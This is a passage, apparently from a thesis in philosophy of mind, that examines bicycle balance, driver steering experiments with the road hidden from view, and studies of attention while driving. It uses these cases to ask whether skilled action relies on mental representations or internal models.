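The rule also doesn't cover how to recover when something goes wrong. If the lean in the example slips from 5 to 6 degrees, the bicycle has to turn in a circle of about 24 metres to keep the fall from speeding up, and in a tighter one to come back. In *The Skill of Bicycle Riding*, a psychology thesis, Doyle (1987) considered whether a rider might do this by steering exactly as that bicycle, speed, road and lean require, or by using a general procedure that works well enough in most conditions. Exact steering would stop the lean at the intended angle,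 while a general procedure would overshoot a little each time. Real riders do overshoot, and weave gently from side to side, which is some evidence that they aren't applying anything as exact as Polanyi's rule.

### Countersteering

A bicycle has to lean right to turn right. Riders start the lean by *countersteering*, which means briefly turning the handlebars away from the turn. The wheels move to the left, which makes the rider lean right, and the handlebars then turn right to stop the fall. Most riders don't know they do this, but Doyle observed that wet tyres leave a track on dry ground in which the front wheel first swings away from the turn.

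Kooijman and colleagues simulated the manoeuvre at 5 metres per second, applying a small, constant leftward twist of about 0.13 newton metres to the handlebars. The front wheel drifted 2 centimetres to the left, the bicycle leaned to the right, and it then settled into a steady right turn although the twist was still to the left. In such a turn, the handlebars would turn further right without the leftward twist. The simulated bicycle took many seconds to reach its final lean, so an actual rider would push harder at first and then ease off.

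The rider can therefore push the handlebars one way while they move the other way. The rider turned right on purpose, but the bicycle itself may have largely caused the big swing of the handlebars into the corner.

### A bicycle that balances itself

Many bicycles will stay up with nobody on them if they are rolling fast enough. Engineers call this *self-stability*. Emmanuel Carvallo in France and Francis Whipple in Cambridge both predicted it mathematically in the late 1890s. Whipple's model treats a bicycle as a frame, a front fork with handlebars, and two wheels, joined by hinges, with 25 numbers for their shapes and masses. For small angles the motion follows a pair of linked equations, which Kooijman and colleagues write in the form

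M q̈ + v C q̇ + (g K₀ + v² K₂) q = 0

Here q stands for the lean angle and the handlebar angle, and the dots mean rates of change. The other letters stand for tables of numbers: M describes how the mass is distributed, C and K₂ describe effects that depend on speed, and K₀ describes the effect of gravity. Entries in these tables link leaning to steering, so that either can cause the other. The solutions are combinations of four terms that grow or shrink over time as e^(λt). If all four values of λ have negative real parts, every small wobble dies away and the bicycle is self-stable at that speed.

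Two explanations were popular for how a lean causes the steering that corrects it. One was the gyroscopic effect: a spinning front wheel that tips to the right also tends to turn to the right. The other was *trail*, the distance by which the front wheel touches the ground behind the line of the steering axis, like the castor on a shopping trolley. In 1970 the chemist David Jones tried to build an unrideable bicycle by adding a second front wheel that spun backwards and cancelled the gyroscopic effect. Jones reports in *The stability of the bicycle*, published in Physics Today, that it was easy to ride. He then gave more importance to trail as the explanation.

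Kooijman and colleagues built a bicycle with neither a net gyroscopic effect nor positive trail. It looked like a folding scooter with small wheels. Counter-rotating discs cancelled the wheels' gyroscopic effect, and the front wheel touched the ground 4 millimetres ahead of the steering axis. Their equations predicted that the bicycle would be self-stable above 2.3 metres per second. When they pushed it off and then hit it sideways, it leaned, steered into the fall and returned to rolling upright. It began to fall only when it had slowed to about 2 metres per second.

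The bicycle steers because the mass attached to its front fork is lower than the mass of the frame and ahead of the steering axis. The lower mass tends to fall faster than the frame, just as a short pencil standing on end falls faster than a tall broomstick. Since the fork and frame are hinged together, this turns the front wheel into the fall. Beyond the condition on λ, the researchers found no simple physical explanation for why the wheel turns by the right amount at the right time. They also found designs that have both trail and gyroscopic wheels but are unstable at every speed.

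The riderless bicycle is a better example for opponents of representations than Merleau-Ponty's soap bubble, because it does part of what a cyclist does. When disturbed, it steers in a way that restores its balance, and we can explain this without supposing that it represents its own lean. But it also shows that good steering isn't enough for action. On Frankfurt's account, its corrections might count as purposive, like the widening of a pupil, but no agent guides them. The bicycle also has no destination. After a knock it returns to upright travel, usually in a new direction, and nothing brings it back to the old one.

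### What Doyle's riders did

Because an ordinary bicycle partly steers itself, a recording of its handlebar movements combines the rider's steering with the bicycle's own. Doyle avoided this by building a bicycle without trail or a gyroscopic effect. The 2011 bicycle shows that a bicycle can be self-stable without either, but Doyle's fell towards whichever side it first tipped when launched without a rider. Two men rode it blindfolded across a hockey pitch as slowly as they could, at just under 3 miles per hour. Each made six runs of about 22 seconds while sensors recorded how fast the bicycle was tipping and the angle of the handlebars.

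The handlebars copied the tipping of the bicycle after a short delay. In simplified form, the control law is:

**rate of turning the handlebars = k × (rate of tipping 60 to 120 milliseconds earlier) + occasional short pushes**

The constant k, called the gain, determines how strongly the rider responds. The bicycle's movements predicted about 70 to 87 per cent of the variation in the handlebar movements that followed.

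The riders needed the pushes because the delayed copy only stops a fall. If the bicycle stopped falling at 3 degrees to the left, its rate of tipping would be zero, and the rider would stay at that lean and ride in a circle. Doyle inferred that when the lean passed some threshold, the riders added a short push towards the side of the lean, which brought the bicycle upright. They had been told not to bother correcting turns, and were unaware that they were correcting them.

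Computer simulations showed how closely the gain has to match the delay. A simulated bicycle that started with a lean of 5 degrees never recovered if the gain was too low. With a gain 40 per cent higher, it stopped falling at 11 degrees. If the gain is too high for the delay, each correction continues after the bicycle has begun to tip the other way, and the wobbles get bigger until the rider falls off. Doyle thought this happens to children who have learned to steer into a fall but do it too hard.

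The riders could not see, and their delay was shorter than the roughly 200 milliseconds that psychologists traditionally allowed for a central decision. Doyle concluded that the signal came from the balance organs of the inner ear and needed hardly any processing before it reached the arms. The experiments on the stretch reflex suggest that speed alone does not rule out an internal model. But the riders' responses followed the irregular tipping of the bicycle too closely to have come from one kind of motor schema, a stored sequence of commands run without feedback. The pushes are less well understood, because the riders had to judge their lean from several senses, and nobody knew how the brain combines them.

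This is good evidence, but only about two people riding an unusual bicycle very slowly. Similar runs on an unmodified bicycle at the same speed looked much the same. For faster riding, Doyle had only one usable recording of a manoeuvre and had to rely on simulation.

### Cook's two neurons

Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, went further and gave a simulated bicycle a direction to travel in. Earlier programs trained by reward had needed well over a thousand practice rides and still rode badly. Cook first had people try to steer the simulated bicycle with a keyboard. Recordings of their rides were of little use. They showed, for instance, that the twist on the handlebars was closely related to how fast the bicycle was turning, but not what a rider should respond to. The riders' own descriptions were more helpful. The riders had just learned the task, and they said the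 trick was to watch the lean and adjust it.

The resulting network has two "neurons", which are simple units that add up their inputs:

**desired lean = σ(c₁ × (desired heading − present heading))**

**twist on the handlebars = c₂ × (desired lean − present lean) − c₃ × rate of tipping**

The function σ keeps the desired lean from becoming too large. A twist is positive if it makes the bicycle lean in the positive direction, and a twist to the left makes it lean to the right. Suppose the bicycle is upright and the desired heading is to the right.

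1. The first neuron's output is a lean to the right.
2. The bicycle is not yet leaning, so the second neuron twists the handlebars left and the bicycle starts to tip right.
3. As it tips faster, the last term in the equation reduces the twist.
4. As the heading approaches the desired one, the desired lean shrinks to zero. The twist now goes to the right, which brings the bicycle upright.

The network countersteers, although Cook gave it no rule for doing so. It followed a trail of points laid out in the shape of handwriting, and followed it better than any of the people whose advice had inspired the network.

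The network has considerable limits. It has steered a bicycle only in simulation, with exact values for heading and lean. Cook set its three constants by hand, though rough values were good enough. It does not damp the wobbles that develop at low speed or in sharp turns, and doing so might take a third neuron. It also relies on a bicycle whose shape helps keep it stable. The desired heading comes from outside the network, so it can steer towards a goal but cannot choose one.

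### Whether the lean signal is a representation

The network's lean signal varies with the lean of the bicycle and helps to control the handlebars. The question of whether this makes the signal a representation is a version of a dispute about James Watt's governor for steam engines. In the governor, the engine's flywheel turns a spindle with two hinged arms that carry metal balls. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

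The philosopher Timothy van Gelder argued in 1995 that the governor works without representations and that the mind might work similarly. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel sets out van Gelder's four arguments and replies to each.

- Van Gelder observed that ordinary explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that they don't need the word, because they already describe the arms as registering the engine's speed for the valve. The valve cannot respond to the speed directly, which is why Watt put the arms there.
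- A mere correlation between arm angle and speed would not make one represent the other. Bechtel agrees, but thinks that the valve's *use* of the angle supplies what is missing.
- Van Gelder then denied that there is a proper correlation, since the arms lag behind whenever the speed is changing. Bechtel replies that a representation can be out of date or wrong.
- Van Gelder's deepest objection was that the arms and the engine continuously affect each other, and that this relationship is too subtle to count as one thing standing for another. Bechtel sees no reason why something can't stand in for a thing that it also affects.

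By this standard, the network's lean signal is a representation because the second neuron uses it in place of the lean itself. The inner-ear signal in Doyle's riders is one too. But the standard is very broad. The builders of the self-stable bicycle arranged its masses so that the angle of the front fork would vary with the lean and move the wheels back under the frame. If that makes the fork's angle a representation of the lean, few people who deny that skill needs representations would object to saying it needs them in this sense.

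A representation in the sense used here must also be able to stand in for something when that thing is absent. If the spindle came loose from the engine, the arms would drop and the valve would open wide, whatever the engine's speed. Likewise, the two-neuron network has no estimate of the lean to use if its sensor fails. Blindfolding Doyle's riders did not test whether they had such an estimate, because they could still feel the bicycle tip.

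The *desired* lean is a more promising candidate, since it specifies a lean that the bicycle doesn't have yet. Yet it can disappear with a little algebra. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

twist = c₂ × σ(c₁ × (desired heading − present heading)) − c₂ × present lean − c₃ × rate of tipping

and a single unit that worked this way would ride identically with no separate state for the desired lean. The behaviour therefore can't show whether such a state exists, and someone would have to look at the wiring. The desired heading does not disappear. If it points towards a place out of sight, something has to keep track of that place, and the network leaves this job to whoever sets the heading.

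### Balancing and riding in traffic

The sociologist Harry Collins thought that Polanyi's example had led people to confuse two kinds of knowledge. Balancing a bicycle, he argued, is hard to put into words only because human bodies and brains are limited. On a small enough asteroid, where a bicycle would fall very slowly, a rider could balance by consulting Polanyi's rule and adjusting the handlebars. Riding in traffic also requires understanding other people. A cyclist at a junction has to judge whether a driver has seen them and will give way, and what a nod or a moment of eye contact means. These conventions differ between countries and change over time, and Collins held that people learn them only by living among others who follow them.

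Doyle made a similar distinction by ranking the cyclist's tasks, starting with not falling over, then turning when one wants to, then avoiding obstacles and getting somewhere. His thesis deals only with the first two. Cook's network could keep a bicycle upright through a crossroads, but someone would have to decide whether to cross.

Collins's distinction limits what a model of balance can contribute to the argument from skilled coping. The clearest example of an action in cycling is riding to work, and the models explain only how the cyclist stays upright. The distinction does not settle where representations begin, since knowing when to give way might itself consist of dispositions.

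### From a mechanism that would work to the one riders use

Even for balance, a successful model shows only that a simple mechanism would be enough. This helps opponents of representations, because it rebuts the claim that a cyclist *must* have an internal model of the bicycle's physics, and the economy argument is at its strongest in cases like this. But the self-stable bicycle, Doyle's control law and the two-neuron network all keep a bicycle upright in different ways, so at most one of them can accurately describe what a given rider does.

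There is little evidence about how people actually balance a bicycle. Kooijman and colleagues called this an open question, and five years later Cain (2016), in *The mysterious biomechanics of riding*, still described the process as "somewhat of a mystery". Cain, Ashton-Miller and Perkins, in *On the skill of balancing while riding a bicycle*, measured 14 people on training rollers because, they said, no one had yet continuously measured how skilled riders differ from novices.

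Doyle's law is the best supported description of real riding, since it came from recordings of riders, while Cook never compared the network's steering with a person's. The two laws also make different predictions about a rider who wants to go straight ahead but is leaning very slightly, at a constant angle. Doyle's law predicts that the rider will leave the handlebars where they are until the lean passes the threshold, whereas Cook's equations predict that the rider will already be twisting them in proportion to the lean.

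## Steering experiments with the road hidden from view

Doyle's blindfolded cyclists could still feel the bicycle tip, but drivers rely far more on sight because they can't feel the lane markings ahead. Psychologists have therefore studied steering by hiding the road from drivers. In a simulator they blank the screen, and in a real car they give the driver glasses with shutters that close.

These *occlusion* experiments are meant to decide between two accounts of steering. Drivers may steer by what they currently sense (*online control*), or by an internal model that predicts how the car and its surroundings will change and that the senses keep up to date (*model-based control*). Hiding the road should disrupt purely online steering at once, whereas drivers guided by an internal model should manage for a while and get worse only as prediction errors build up.

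The test works only if drivers have to do something while they cannot see. Suppose a car travels along a straight road at 100 km/h while pointing half a degree off the road's direction. It drifts sideways at about 24 centimetres a second, so after two seconds it has moved about half a metre and is probably still in its lane. A driver can get through those two seconds by holding the wheel still, without predicting anything.

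### The two movements in a lane change

Changing lanes is a better test because the driver has to turn the wheel both ways. Moving one lane to the right goes like this:

1. The driver turns the wheel to the right, and the car starts to rotate to the right.
2. The driver brings the wheel back to the centre. The car stops rotating but now travels diagonally across the road.
3. The driver turns the wheel to the *left* of centre, which rotates the car back until it is parallel with the road.
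4. The driver centres the wheel again.

Step 3 is easy to overlook. Nguyen and Benderius (2025), in *Intermittent control and retinal optic flow when maintaining a curvilinear path*, give a simplified formula that shows why it is necessary:

**sideways speed = forward speed × sin(angle between the car and the road)**

The position of the steering wheel controls how fast the angle between the car and the road changes, so centring the wheel keeps that angle constant and the car continues to move sideways. At 45 km/h, a car pointing 5 degrees away from the road's direction moves sideways at about 1.1 metres a second and crosses a lane 3.5 metres wide in just over three seconds.

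### Lane changes in the dark

Godthelp (1985), in *Precognitive Control*, tested the idea that drivers program a lane change in advance and so hardly need to watch the road while they carry it out. In one experiment, drivers in a fixed simulator lost sight of the road for one second during the first wheel movement of every other lane change. In another, drivers in a real car lost sight of it for three seconds, which covered the whole time they were pulling out. The size of their wheel movements varied, with a standard deviation of about 9 per cent. Losing sight of the road made drivers slightly worse at matching the size of a movement to its timing, but had little effect on where the car went. Godthelp concluded that a brief loss of vision does not dramatically harm performance of a pre-programmed task.

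Other studies seemed to show the same. Xu's doctoral thesis, *Sensorimotor Basis of Motor Vehicle Control* (2016), describes a later experiment by Godthelp in which drivers took bends equally well with and without an occlusion of about a second and a half. Hildreth and colleagues found in 2000 that drivers could still correct their position in the lane when they lost sight of the road for two seconds. But in these studies the road reappeared straight after the occlusion, so drivers could see how they had done and improve on later attempts. Xu also doubts that anyone can complete a normal lane change in two seconds.

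Guy Wallis and colleagues removed both problems in 2002. Their simulator hid the road for the whole manoeuvre and never showed drivers where they had ended up. The drivers turned the wheel towards the new lane and centred it, as they did when they could see, but left out the return movement, so the simulated car continued diagonally off the road. When the researchers did show drivers the result after each attempt, the drivers learned within several tries to complete the manoeuvre.

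In 2007 Wallis and colleagues repeated the test in a simulator on a moving platform, which tilted and turned the driver along with the simulated car. The drivers made the same mistake, and their wheel movements closely resembled the ones they made to turn a corner. Glimpses of a tenth of a second were enough to correct the mistake if they came at the right moments, such as just before the return movement was due.

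Lappi and Mole (2018), in *Visuomotor Control, Eye Movements, and Steering*, describe Wallis and colleagues' explanation as a "turn and look" strategy, in which drivers plan only the first movement and seeing its result prompts the next. If this is right, drivers have no ready-made program for a lane change, and any internal model they use does not predict very far ahead.

An experiment on avoiding obstacles makes this explanation harder to accept. To go round an obstacle and return to the original lane, a driver has to turn the wheel one way, then the other, then the first way again to straighten up. Cloete and Wallis reported in 2009 that simulator drivers without vision made the first two movements but not the third. If drivers needed to see the road before each movement, they would have stopped after the first.

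Cloete and Wallis suggested that drivers misunderstand the steering wheel. People steer as if turning it made the car slide sideways while still facing down the road, and centring it stopped the slide. The drivers made one movement to change lanes and two to go round an obstacle, which would have worked if cars moved like this.

Later experiments ruled out some simpler explanations. Xu found the same mistake on a circular road, where the driver has to hold the wheel at an angle throughout. This ruled out the explanation that a steering wheel tends to centre itself on a straight road, so drivers might never have learned how much of the return movement is their own. In *When flow is not enough*, Xu and Wallis (2018) gave drivers *optic flow*, the streaming of visual texture past a moving observer, but no physical target to steer towards. Drivers still made the mistake, although people can judge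 their direction of travel quite accurately from optic flow.

### The same drivers in a real car

Xu then took the experiment out of the simulator. To measure whether drivers straightened up, the thesis uses a *return ratio*:

**return ratio = (largest heading angle − final heading angle) / largest heading angle**

A ratio of 1 means the driver brought the car fully back to its original direction, and 0 means the driver did not straighten it at all. The ratio measures only direction, so a driver can score 1 and still end up in the wrong place.

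Xu first tested 41 drivers in a fixed simulator. Without vision, their ratios averaged 0.30. Xu excluded ten people who scored 0.5 or more, partly because word of the experiment may have spread around the university. Seventeen of the others then drove a car on a test site at about 45 km/h, with someone in the passenger seat working the pedals. Each made ten lane changes with normal vision and ten with the shutter glasses closed. The glasses stayed closed until the car had returned to the start, so drivers never saw the result of their blind attempts.

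In the car, these drivers straightened the car without seeing the road. Their ratios averaged 1.06 without vision and 1.07 with it, and every driver's average without vision was between 0.76 and 1.39. In the simulator, the same people had averaged 0.16 without vision. When they returned to the simulator after driving the car, they averaged 0.31 without vision and 0.99 with it.

Xu attributes the difference mainly to what drivers feel. A lane change pushes the driver to one side and then to the other. On the test site these pushes peaked at about a fifth of the force of gravity, well above the smallest push that the balance organs of the inner ear can detect. A moving platform can tilt and turn a driver but reproduces little of this sideways push. Pressure from the seat belt and sensations from the muscles may have helped too. The lanes on the site were only about 100 metres long, which made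 some drivers steer more sharply than they would on a motorway. A gentle lane change may therefore provide weaker cues.

This result greatly weakens the first interpretation as an account of ordinary driving. Drivers of real cars do not need to look before they straighten up, and they do not steer as if the car slid sideways. They may still rely on the mistaken idea that it does in a simulator, where they have little else to go on, but even there they may do so only when driving forwards. In a pilot study, Xu asked nine people to reverse a simulated car into a parking space without vision, which also takes two opposite wheel movements. Most attempted the second movement, but their ratios ranged from 0.16 to 3.06, and the comparison with driving forwards failed because the car was too slow for drivers to finish a lane change in the time allowed.

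Drivers could still feel the car move during the real lane changes, so we can't conclude that an internal model guided them. Xu considers whether drivers have an internal model of the car that draws on these sensations, or simply expect a push one way and then the other. A driver who followed the simpler rule would steer back until the opposite push came, without predicting the car's path.

A typical driver's ratios had a standard deviation of 0.46 without vision and 0.18 with it. If something in the driver had accurately tracked how far the car turned, a large turn outwards should have led to an equally large turn back, and the ratio should have stayed near 1 on every attempt. A return movement of roughly standard size could produce the same average with much more scatter. The actual scatter fits a standard movement better, though imprecise tracking would also produce it.

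### Steering by two points on the road

Testing online control properly requires a hypothesis about what information drivers use. Salvucci and Gray (2004), in *A two-point visual control model of steering*, proposed that drivers need only two points on the road to steer. A near point shows whether the car is in the middle of its lane, and a far point shows where the road is going. Neumann and Deml (2011), in *The Two-Point Visual Control Model of Steering*, put the near region about 8 metres in front of the car and the far region 0.9 seconds ahead, which is 18 metres at 72 km/h.

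The driver responds only to the *visual direction* of each point, meaning the angle between that point and straight ahead:

**dφ/dt = k_f × dθ_f/dt + k_n × dθ_n/dt + k_I × θ_n**

- φ is the steering angle, so dφ/dt is how fast the driver turns the wheel.
- θ_f and θ_n are the directions of the far and near points. Angles to the right are positive.
- k_f × dθ_f/dt turns the wheel when the far point moves across the driver's view, for example because a bend is coming up.
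- k_n × dθ_n/dt does the same for the near point and helps to keep the car steady.
- k_I × θ_n keeps turning the wheel for as long as the near point is off to one side, which brings the car back to the middle of the lane.
- k_f, k_n and k_I are constants that determine how strongly the driver responds to each.

Suppose a car is travelling parallel to a straight road but 30 centimetres to the left of the middle of its lane. The near point, 8 metres ahead, is about 2 degrees to the right. The directions of the near and far points are both steady, so only the last term has any effect, and the driver starts turning the wheel to the right. As the car rotates to the right, both points swing left in the driver's view. The other two terms become negative, and the driver turns the wheel back before the car turns too far.

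The formula needs no map of the road and no prediction of where the car will be. It can also produce a lane change if the driver picks both points in the new lane, and Xu reports that Salvucci and Gray's simulated lane changes resembled those of human drivers. But it can't be applied when the road disappears, because the driver can't see the direction of either point. Salvucci and Gray accepted that the model might need an extra component for periods when drivers are not paying attention.

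Much of the evidence that drivers steer by two separate points on the road comes from a 1995 experiment by Land and Horwood. They hid all of a simulated winding road except for strips one degree high. With only a far strip visible, drivers steered smoothly but strayed from their position in the lane. With only a near strip, they kept their position but steered jerkily. With one strip of each kind, they steered about as well as when they could see the whole road.

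Kountouriotis, Floyd and colleagues (2011) note in *The role of gaze and road edge information during high-speed locomotion* that a slow display may have caused this pattern. Land and Horwood's simulator redrew the picture only about seven times a second, and the pattern largely disappeared when Cloete and Wallis redrew it ten times as often.

Several later experiments also support the division of labour between near and far. In those cited in *Steering bends and changing lanes* (Okafuji, Mole and colleagues, 2018), drivers steered less smoothly without the far road and less accurately without the near road. In the paper's own simulator study, 20 drivers steered round bends and changed lanes while the researchers hid the road edges, the ground texture or both, either near the car or further off. The road edges affected steering most, but optic flow from the whole scene also helped, in a way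 that two points alone could not account for.

### The case for internal models

Lappi and Mole think that driving needs more than responses to what is currently in view. They distinguish three ways of preparing for what is coming:

- *Prospective control* responds to something visible now that indicates what will happen later. The far point is an example.
- *Ballistic control* runs off a stored sequence of movements without feedback, which Doyle ruled out for cyclists.
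- *Predictive control* uses an internal model to work out the likely results of different movements, and corrects errors along the way as a comparator does.

Only predictive control requires an internal model. A driver who starts turning the wheel before reaching a bend anticipates it, but may do so just by responding to the sight of the bend.

Part of Lappi and Mole's case is that drivers often look away from the road, at mirrors, signs and passengers, yet keep steering adequately. An internal model that tracks the road while they look away would explain this, but drivers may not need to steer continuously. Nguyen and Benderius recorded 14 people driving round bends in virtual reality and described their steering as a series of short, overlapping corrections, each lasting 0.28 to 0.69 seconds. They argue that people correct their steering only when they perceive a need to. Someone who steers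 like this can glance at a mirror between corrections without predicting anything, although Nguyen and Benderius think that internal models contribute to the corrections.

Lappi and Mole's better evidence comes from where drivers look. Drivers mostly look at the part of the road they will reach in about two seconds, and their hands follow their eyes about a second later. Now and then they glance much further ahead and then back. These *look-ahead* glances are not directly connected to what the hands are doing at the time, so they have no function in the two-point model.

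To explain these results, Lappi and Mole propose that drivers choose a few *waypoints*, places on the road that they intend to pass through, and keep track of them while steering towards the nearest one. This would explain how a skilled driver can enter the first bend of a chicane so as to make the second easier. Lappi and Mole do not suppose that drivers have a detailed three-dimensional map in their heads. Brain imaging gives their proposal some indirect support. Areas towards the back of the brain that are active when people steer with a view of the road ahead also seem to help people remember where things are once they are out of sight.

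A defender of online control could reply that good steering may follow from looking in the right places. *Can gaze control steering?* reports that two very simple formulas, given the direction of drivers' gaze, each steered a simulated car through a series of S-bends. The paper does not claim that the brain works this way, and its result does not explain how the driver's eyes find the right places. *Humans Use Predictive Gaze Strategies to Target Waypoints for Steering* similarly criticizes online models in general for describing only what happens after the driver has picked up the relevant information.

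### The case for online control

In a 2015 review of experiments on walking, catching and steering, Zhao and Warren argued for online control. They concluded that current visual information is necessary and sufficient for people to perform at their normal level, and that an internal model of the world is neither. People can still act after losing sight of a target, but they do so less well, and simple strategies may explain what they manage. For example, someone who seems to predict the path of a falling ball may have learned over many attempts where to put their hand.

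This makes online control harder to refute, because a driver who steers badly in the dark is no longer a counterexample. Zhao and Warren would need to say how complicated a strategy can become before it counts as an internal model. Their answer, as Xu describes it, is that a learned strategy of this kind applies to one narrow task, whereas an internal model should work across tasks and conditions. Simulator drivers made the same kind of mistake when changing lanes and when going round an obstacle. This matters by that standard because it suggests a shared cause, perhaps a faulty model of how the car responds to the wheel.

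In *The role of spatial knowledge in guiding high-speed steering*, Roessling and Fajen (2025) tested another prediction of the model-based account, that knowing a road should help people steer along it. Twenty people drove a simulated car along winding roads about 3 kilometres long, with patches of fog hiding parts of the road. One group drove the same road on every trial. The other drove a different road each time until the tenth trial, when it drove the first group's road. Fog changed how fast people drove and how much their steering varied, but knowing the road made no significant difference, even in the fog.

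This is modest support for online control. Roessling and Fajen acknowledge that ten drives may have been too few for people to learn the road, and a commuter may have driven the same route a thousand times. With only 20 people in two groups, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit. A driver can also have a good internal model of how the car responds without remembering the road.

### What would count as a representation

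The experiments that best distinguish the two accounts had simulator drivers steer without seeing the road or feeling realistic forces. The drivers left the car pointing the wrong way, so they cannot have been relying on an accurate internal model of the car. But purely online control makes the second movement round the obstacle hard to explain, because drivers had no sight of the road and no sideways push to prompt them to turn back. They must have used something besides current information. Most researchers could accept a mixed view, in which drivers steer mainly by current information but can also plan a movement or two without it.

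Whether that "something" is a mental representation depends on what it is. An estimate of where the lane is while the road is hidden would easily meet the philosophers' definition, since it would stand in for a lane the driver cannot see. Remembered waypoints would also qualify if they keep guiding the driver while the road ahead is out of sight. A model of how the car responds to the wheel is a less clear case, as was the model of the arm behind the stretch reflex.

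Drivers who left out the return movement in the simulator made it in the real car, then left it out again back in the simulator. If the mistake came from a single false belief about steering wheels, it would show that the drivers represent the car, since only something that represents the car could misrepresent it. But such a belief should have affected them in both places. Two different dispositions, one of which depends on feeling the car move, would explain the pattern at least as well.

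The obstacle experiments are harder to explain by dispositions alone. Once the road has disappeared, a driver who means to change lanes has the same dark screen and wheel as one who means to go round an obstacle and come back, yet the first makes one movement and the second makes two. The difference has to come from what the driver is trying to do, as it did for the commuter who reaches the same junction on Monday and on Sunday. An opponent of representations could say that the instruction gives the driver a temporary disposition to turn out and then back, or sets off a practised sequence. That may be enough for such a short manoeuvre, but the opponent would still have to accept that the situation in front of the driver does not explain the steering by itself.

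## Studies of attention, awareness and explicit knowledge in drivers and cyclists

The philosopher David Armstrong described how a driver on a long, monotonous road can suddenly "come to" and realise that he has driven for miles without being conscious of it. He has kept the car on the road, used the brake and perhaps changed gear. Armstrong first mentioned the case in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), and in later work he used a long-distance truck driver as the example. People often cite such drives as examples of skilled action without consciousness.

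Armstrong himself concluded only that the truck driver lacked *introspective* consciousness, which is awareness of one's own mental states. As Stoljar explains in *Armstrong's Just-so story about Consciousness*, Armstrong distinguished this from *perceptual* consciousness, which is awareness of things like the road. On his view, the driver saw the road but was not aware of seeing it. Stoljar objects that the driver was not paying attention to the road or the gears either. If a state needs enough attention to be conscious, as many philosophers think, the driver may have lacked ordinary consciousness of the road as well.

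The driver may also have been aware of the road in both senses and then forgotten it, since "coming to" only tests memory. A driver who recalls nothing of the last ten miles may have been unaware of them, or may have been aware of each bend for a second or two and then forgotten it. Someone would have to question the driver during the drive to tell which.

### Asking people while they drive

Osborn and Blackmore (2006), in *Toward a Science of Consciousness*, studied what people were aware of while driving in a racing video game. Seventeen people drove around Edinburgh in the game while listening to *The Hitch Hiker's Guide to the Galaxy* through headphones. Sixteen times in 20 minutes, a light appeared on the screen or a buzzer sounded, and they had to say what they had been aware of just before. Independent judges then sorted the answers by whether they concerned driving.

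The experiment tested Daniel Dennett's theory that there is no fact about which of two experiences was conscious until something, such as a question, leads the person to decide. On that theory, the light should have prompted more answers about driving than the buzzer did. But driving came up about equally often, in 74 of 128 answers after the light and 70 of 127 after the buzzer.

People were therefore aware of driving a little over half the time, even with a story to follow. Racing through a city in a game probably takes more concentration than a familiar commute, so the proportion may differ on real roads. The researchers also didn't test what people remembered at the end. Using the same method on a familiar route and then asking drivers what they recalled could show how much of the apparent lack of awareness in Armstrong's case is forgetting.

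Skilled people seem to remember less than novices about the details of what they have just done. Bermúdez, in *Do we reflect while performing skillful actions?*, describes a 2002 experiment in which Beilock and colleagues asked golfers to explain how to putt, and later to list the steps they had taken in their last putt. Experts gave longer general explanations than novices but shorter accounts of their own putt. Some philosophers argue that people can report whatever passes through working memory, the short-term store they use in reasoning, so the experts can't have used it to control the steps of the putt. That conclusion is reasonable for the steps, but a golfer could still have kept the hole and the slope of the green in mind throughout.

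Bermúdez thinks experts have to do something like this, because thinking about the parts of a movement disrupts it, and so does losing sight of its aim. In a 2011 study he cites, being watched made people worse at tasks they did intuitively, while high stakes made them worse at tasks that relied on working memory. He compares losing sight of the aim to leaving the office for the sweet shop but driving home instead. If he is right, a commuter might change gear without thinking about it but still need to keep the destination in mind. However, he argues this only for experts and defers the question of everyday habits.

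### Whether changing gear takes attention

Changing gear is a stock example of something drivers do automatically. In *How automatic is manual gear shifting?*, Shinar, Meir and Ben-Shoham (1998) tested whether it is. Novice and experienced drivers drove manual or automatic cars through a town centre, a route with frequent gear changes for those in manual cars. The researchers measured how well the drivers detected and remembered road signs. Novices in manual cars detected fewer signs than novices in automatic ones. The type of gearbox made no such difference for experienced drivers.

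The test assumes that attention is limited, so if changing gear uses some of it, less is left for noticing signs. The result suggests that practice removes most of this demand on attention. Experienced drivers' gear changes may still take a little attention, since a test of this kind could easily miss a small effect. The drivers may also have been aware of changing gear, because people are often aware of things that take no effort, such as music in the background.

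The study also provides no evidence for or against representations. A defender of motor schemata would predict this result, because a practised schema is supposed to free the driver's attention for other things. Dreyfus would predict it too, because on his account the expert simply responds to the sound of the engine.

### Twenty sessions on one road

In *Does Familiarity breed inattention?*, Charlton and Starkey (2012) studied drivers as they became familiar with a road. They recruited 29 people to drive a simulated rural road in New Zealand over three months, and 24 of them completed all 20 sessions. Each session consisted of two 12-kilometre drives in a real car body in front of a wide screen. The researchers told drivers to sound the horn whenever they noticed a Volkswagen Beetle or anything interesting, unusual or hazardous, and to say aloud what it was. One Beetle came towards them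 on each drive. A control group of 30 people drove the road in a single session.

By the fifth or sixth session, drivers had begun to say, unprompted, that they were "zoning out" or "going on autopilot". They rated the driving as easier and easier until about the seventh session, and they reported fewer and fewer things. In three sessions, the researchers changed parts of the road without warning. The table gives the percentage of practised drivers who reported each change.

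| Change | Session 3 | Session 12 | Session 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre line missing for 160 metres | 83% | 88% | 92% |
| Edge lines missing for 160 metres | 48% | 69% | 83% |
| Three white dots across the lane | 21% | 23% | 29% |
| Oncoming police car | 62% | 69% | 63% |
| New warning sign (a different one each time) | 41% | 35% | 21% |

Nobody noticed when a large farm silo disappeared, and only two people reported that a direction sign had changed from English to German. In session 19, 63 per cent of the control group reported the new pedestrian warning sign, three times the rate among the practised drivers. But practice made drivers better at noticing missing lane markings. On average, they reported the missing centre line about 7 metres before the gap in session 3 and about 20 metres before it in session 19. They also learned to spot the Beetles from further away, at about 44 metres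 in session 5 and nearly 200 metres on the second drive of session 10.

Charlton and Starkey call this "driving without awareness", which is misleading if it suggests that drivers were aware of nothing. They named the missing lines aloud, so they were aware of them by then. Practice seems to have changed what they noticed. They kept noticing things that helped them steer, or that they had practised looking for, and overlooked much of the rest. Boredom may also explain some of the decline in reports, since a barn is no longer interesting on the fifteenth drive. It is a less convincing explanation for the sign in German, although drivers who know the way may see a sign without reading it.

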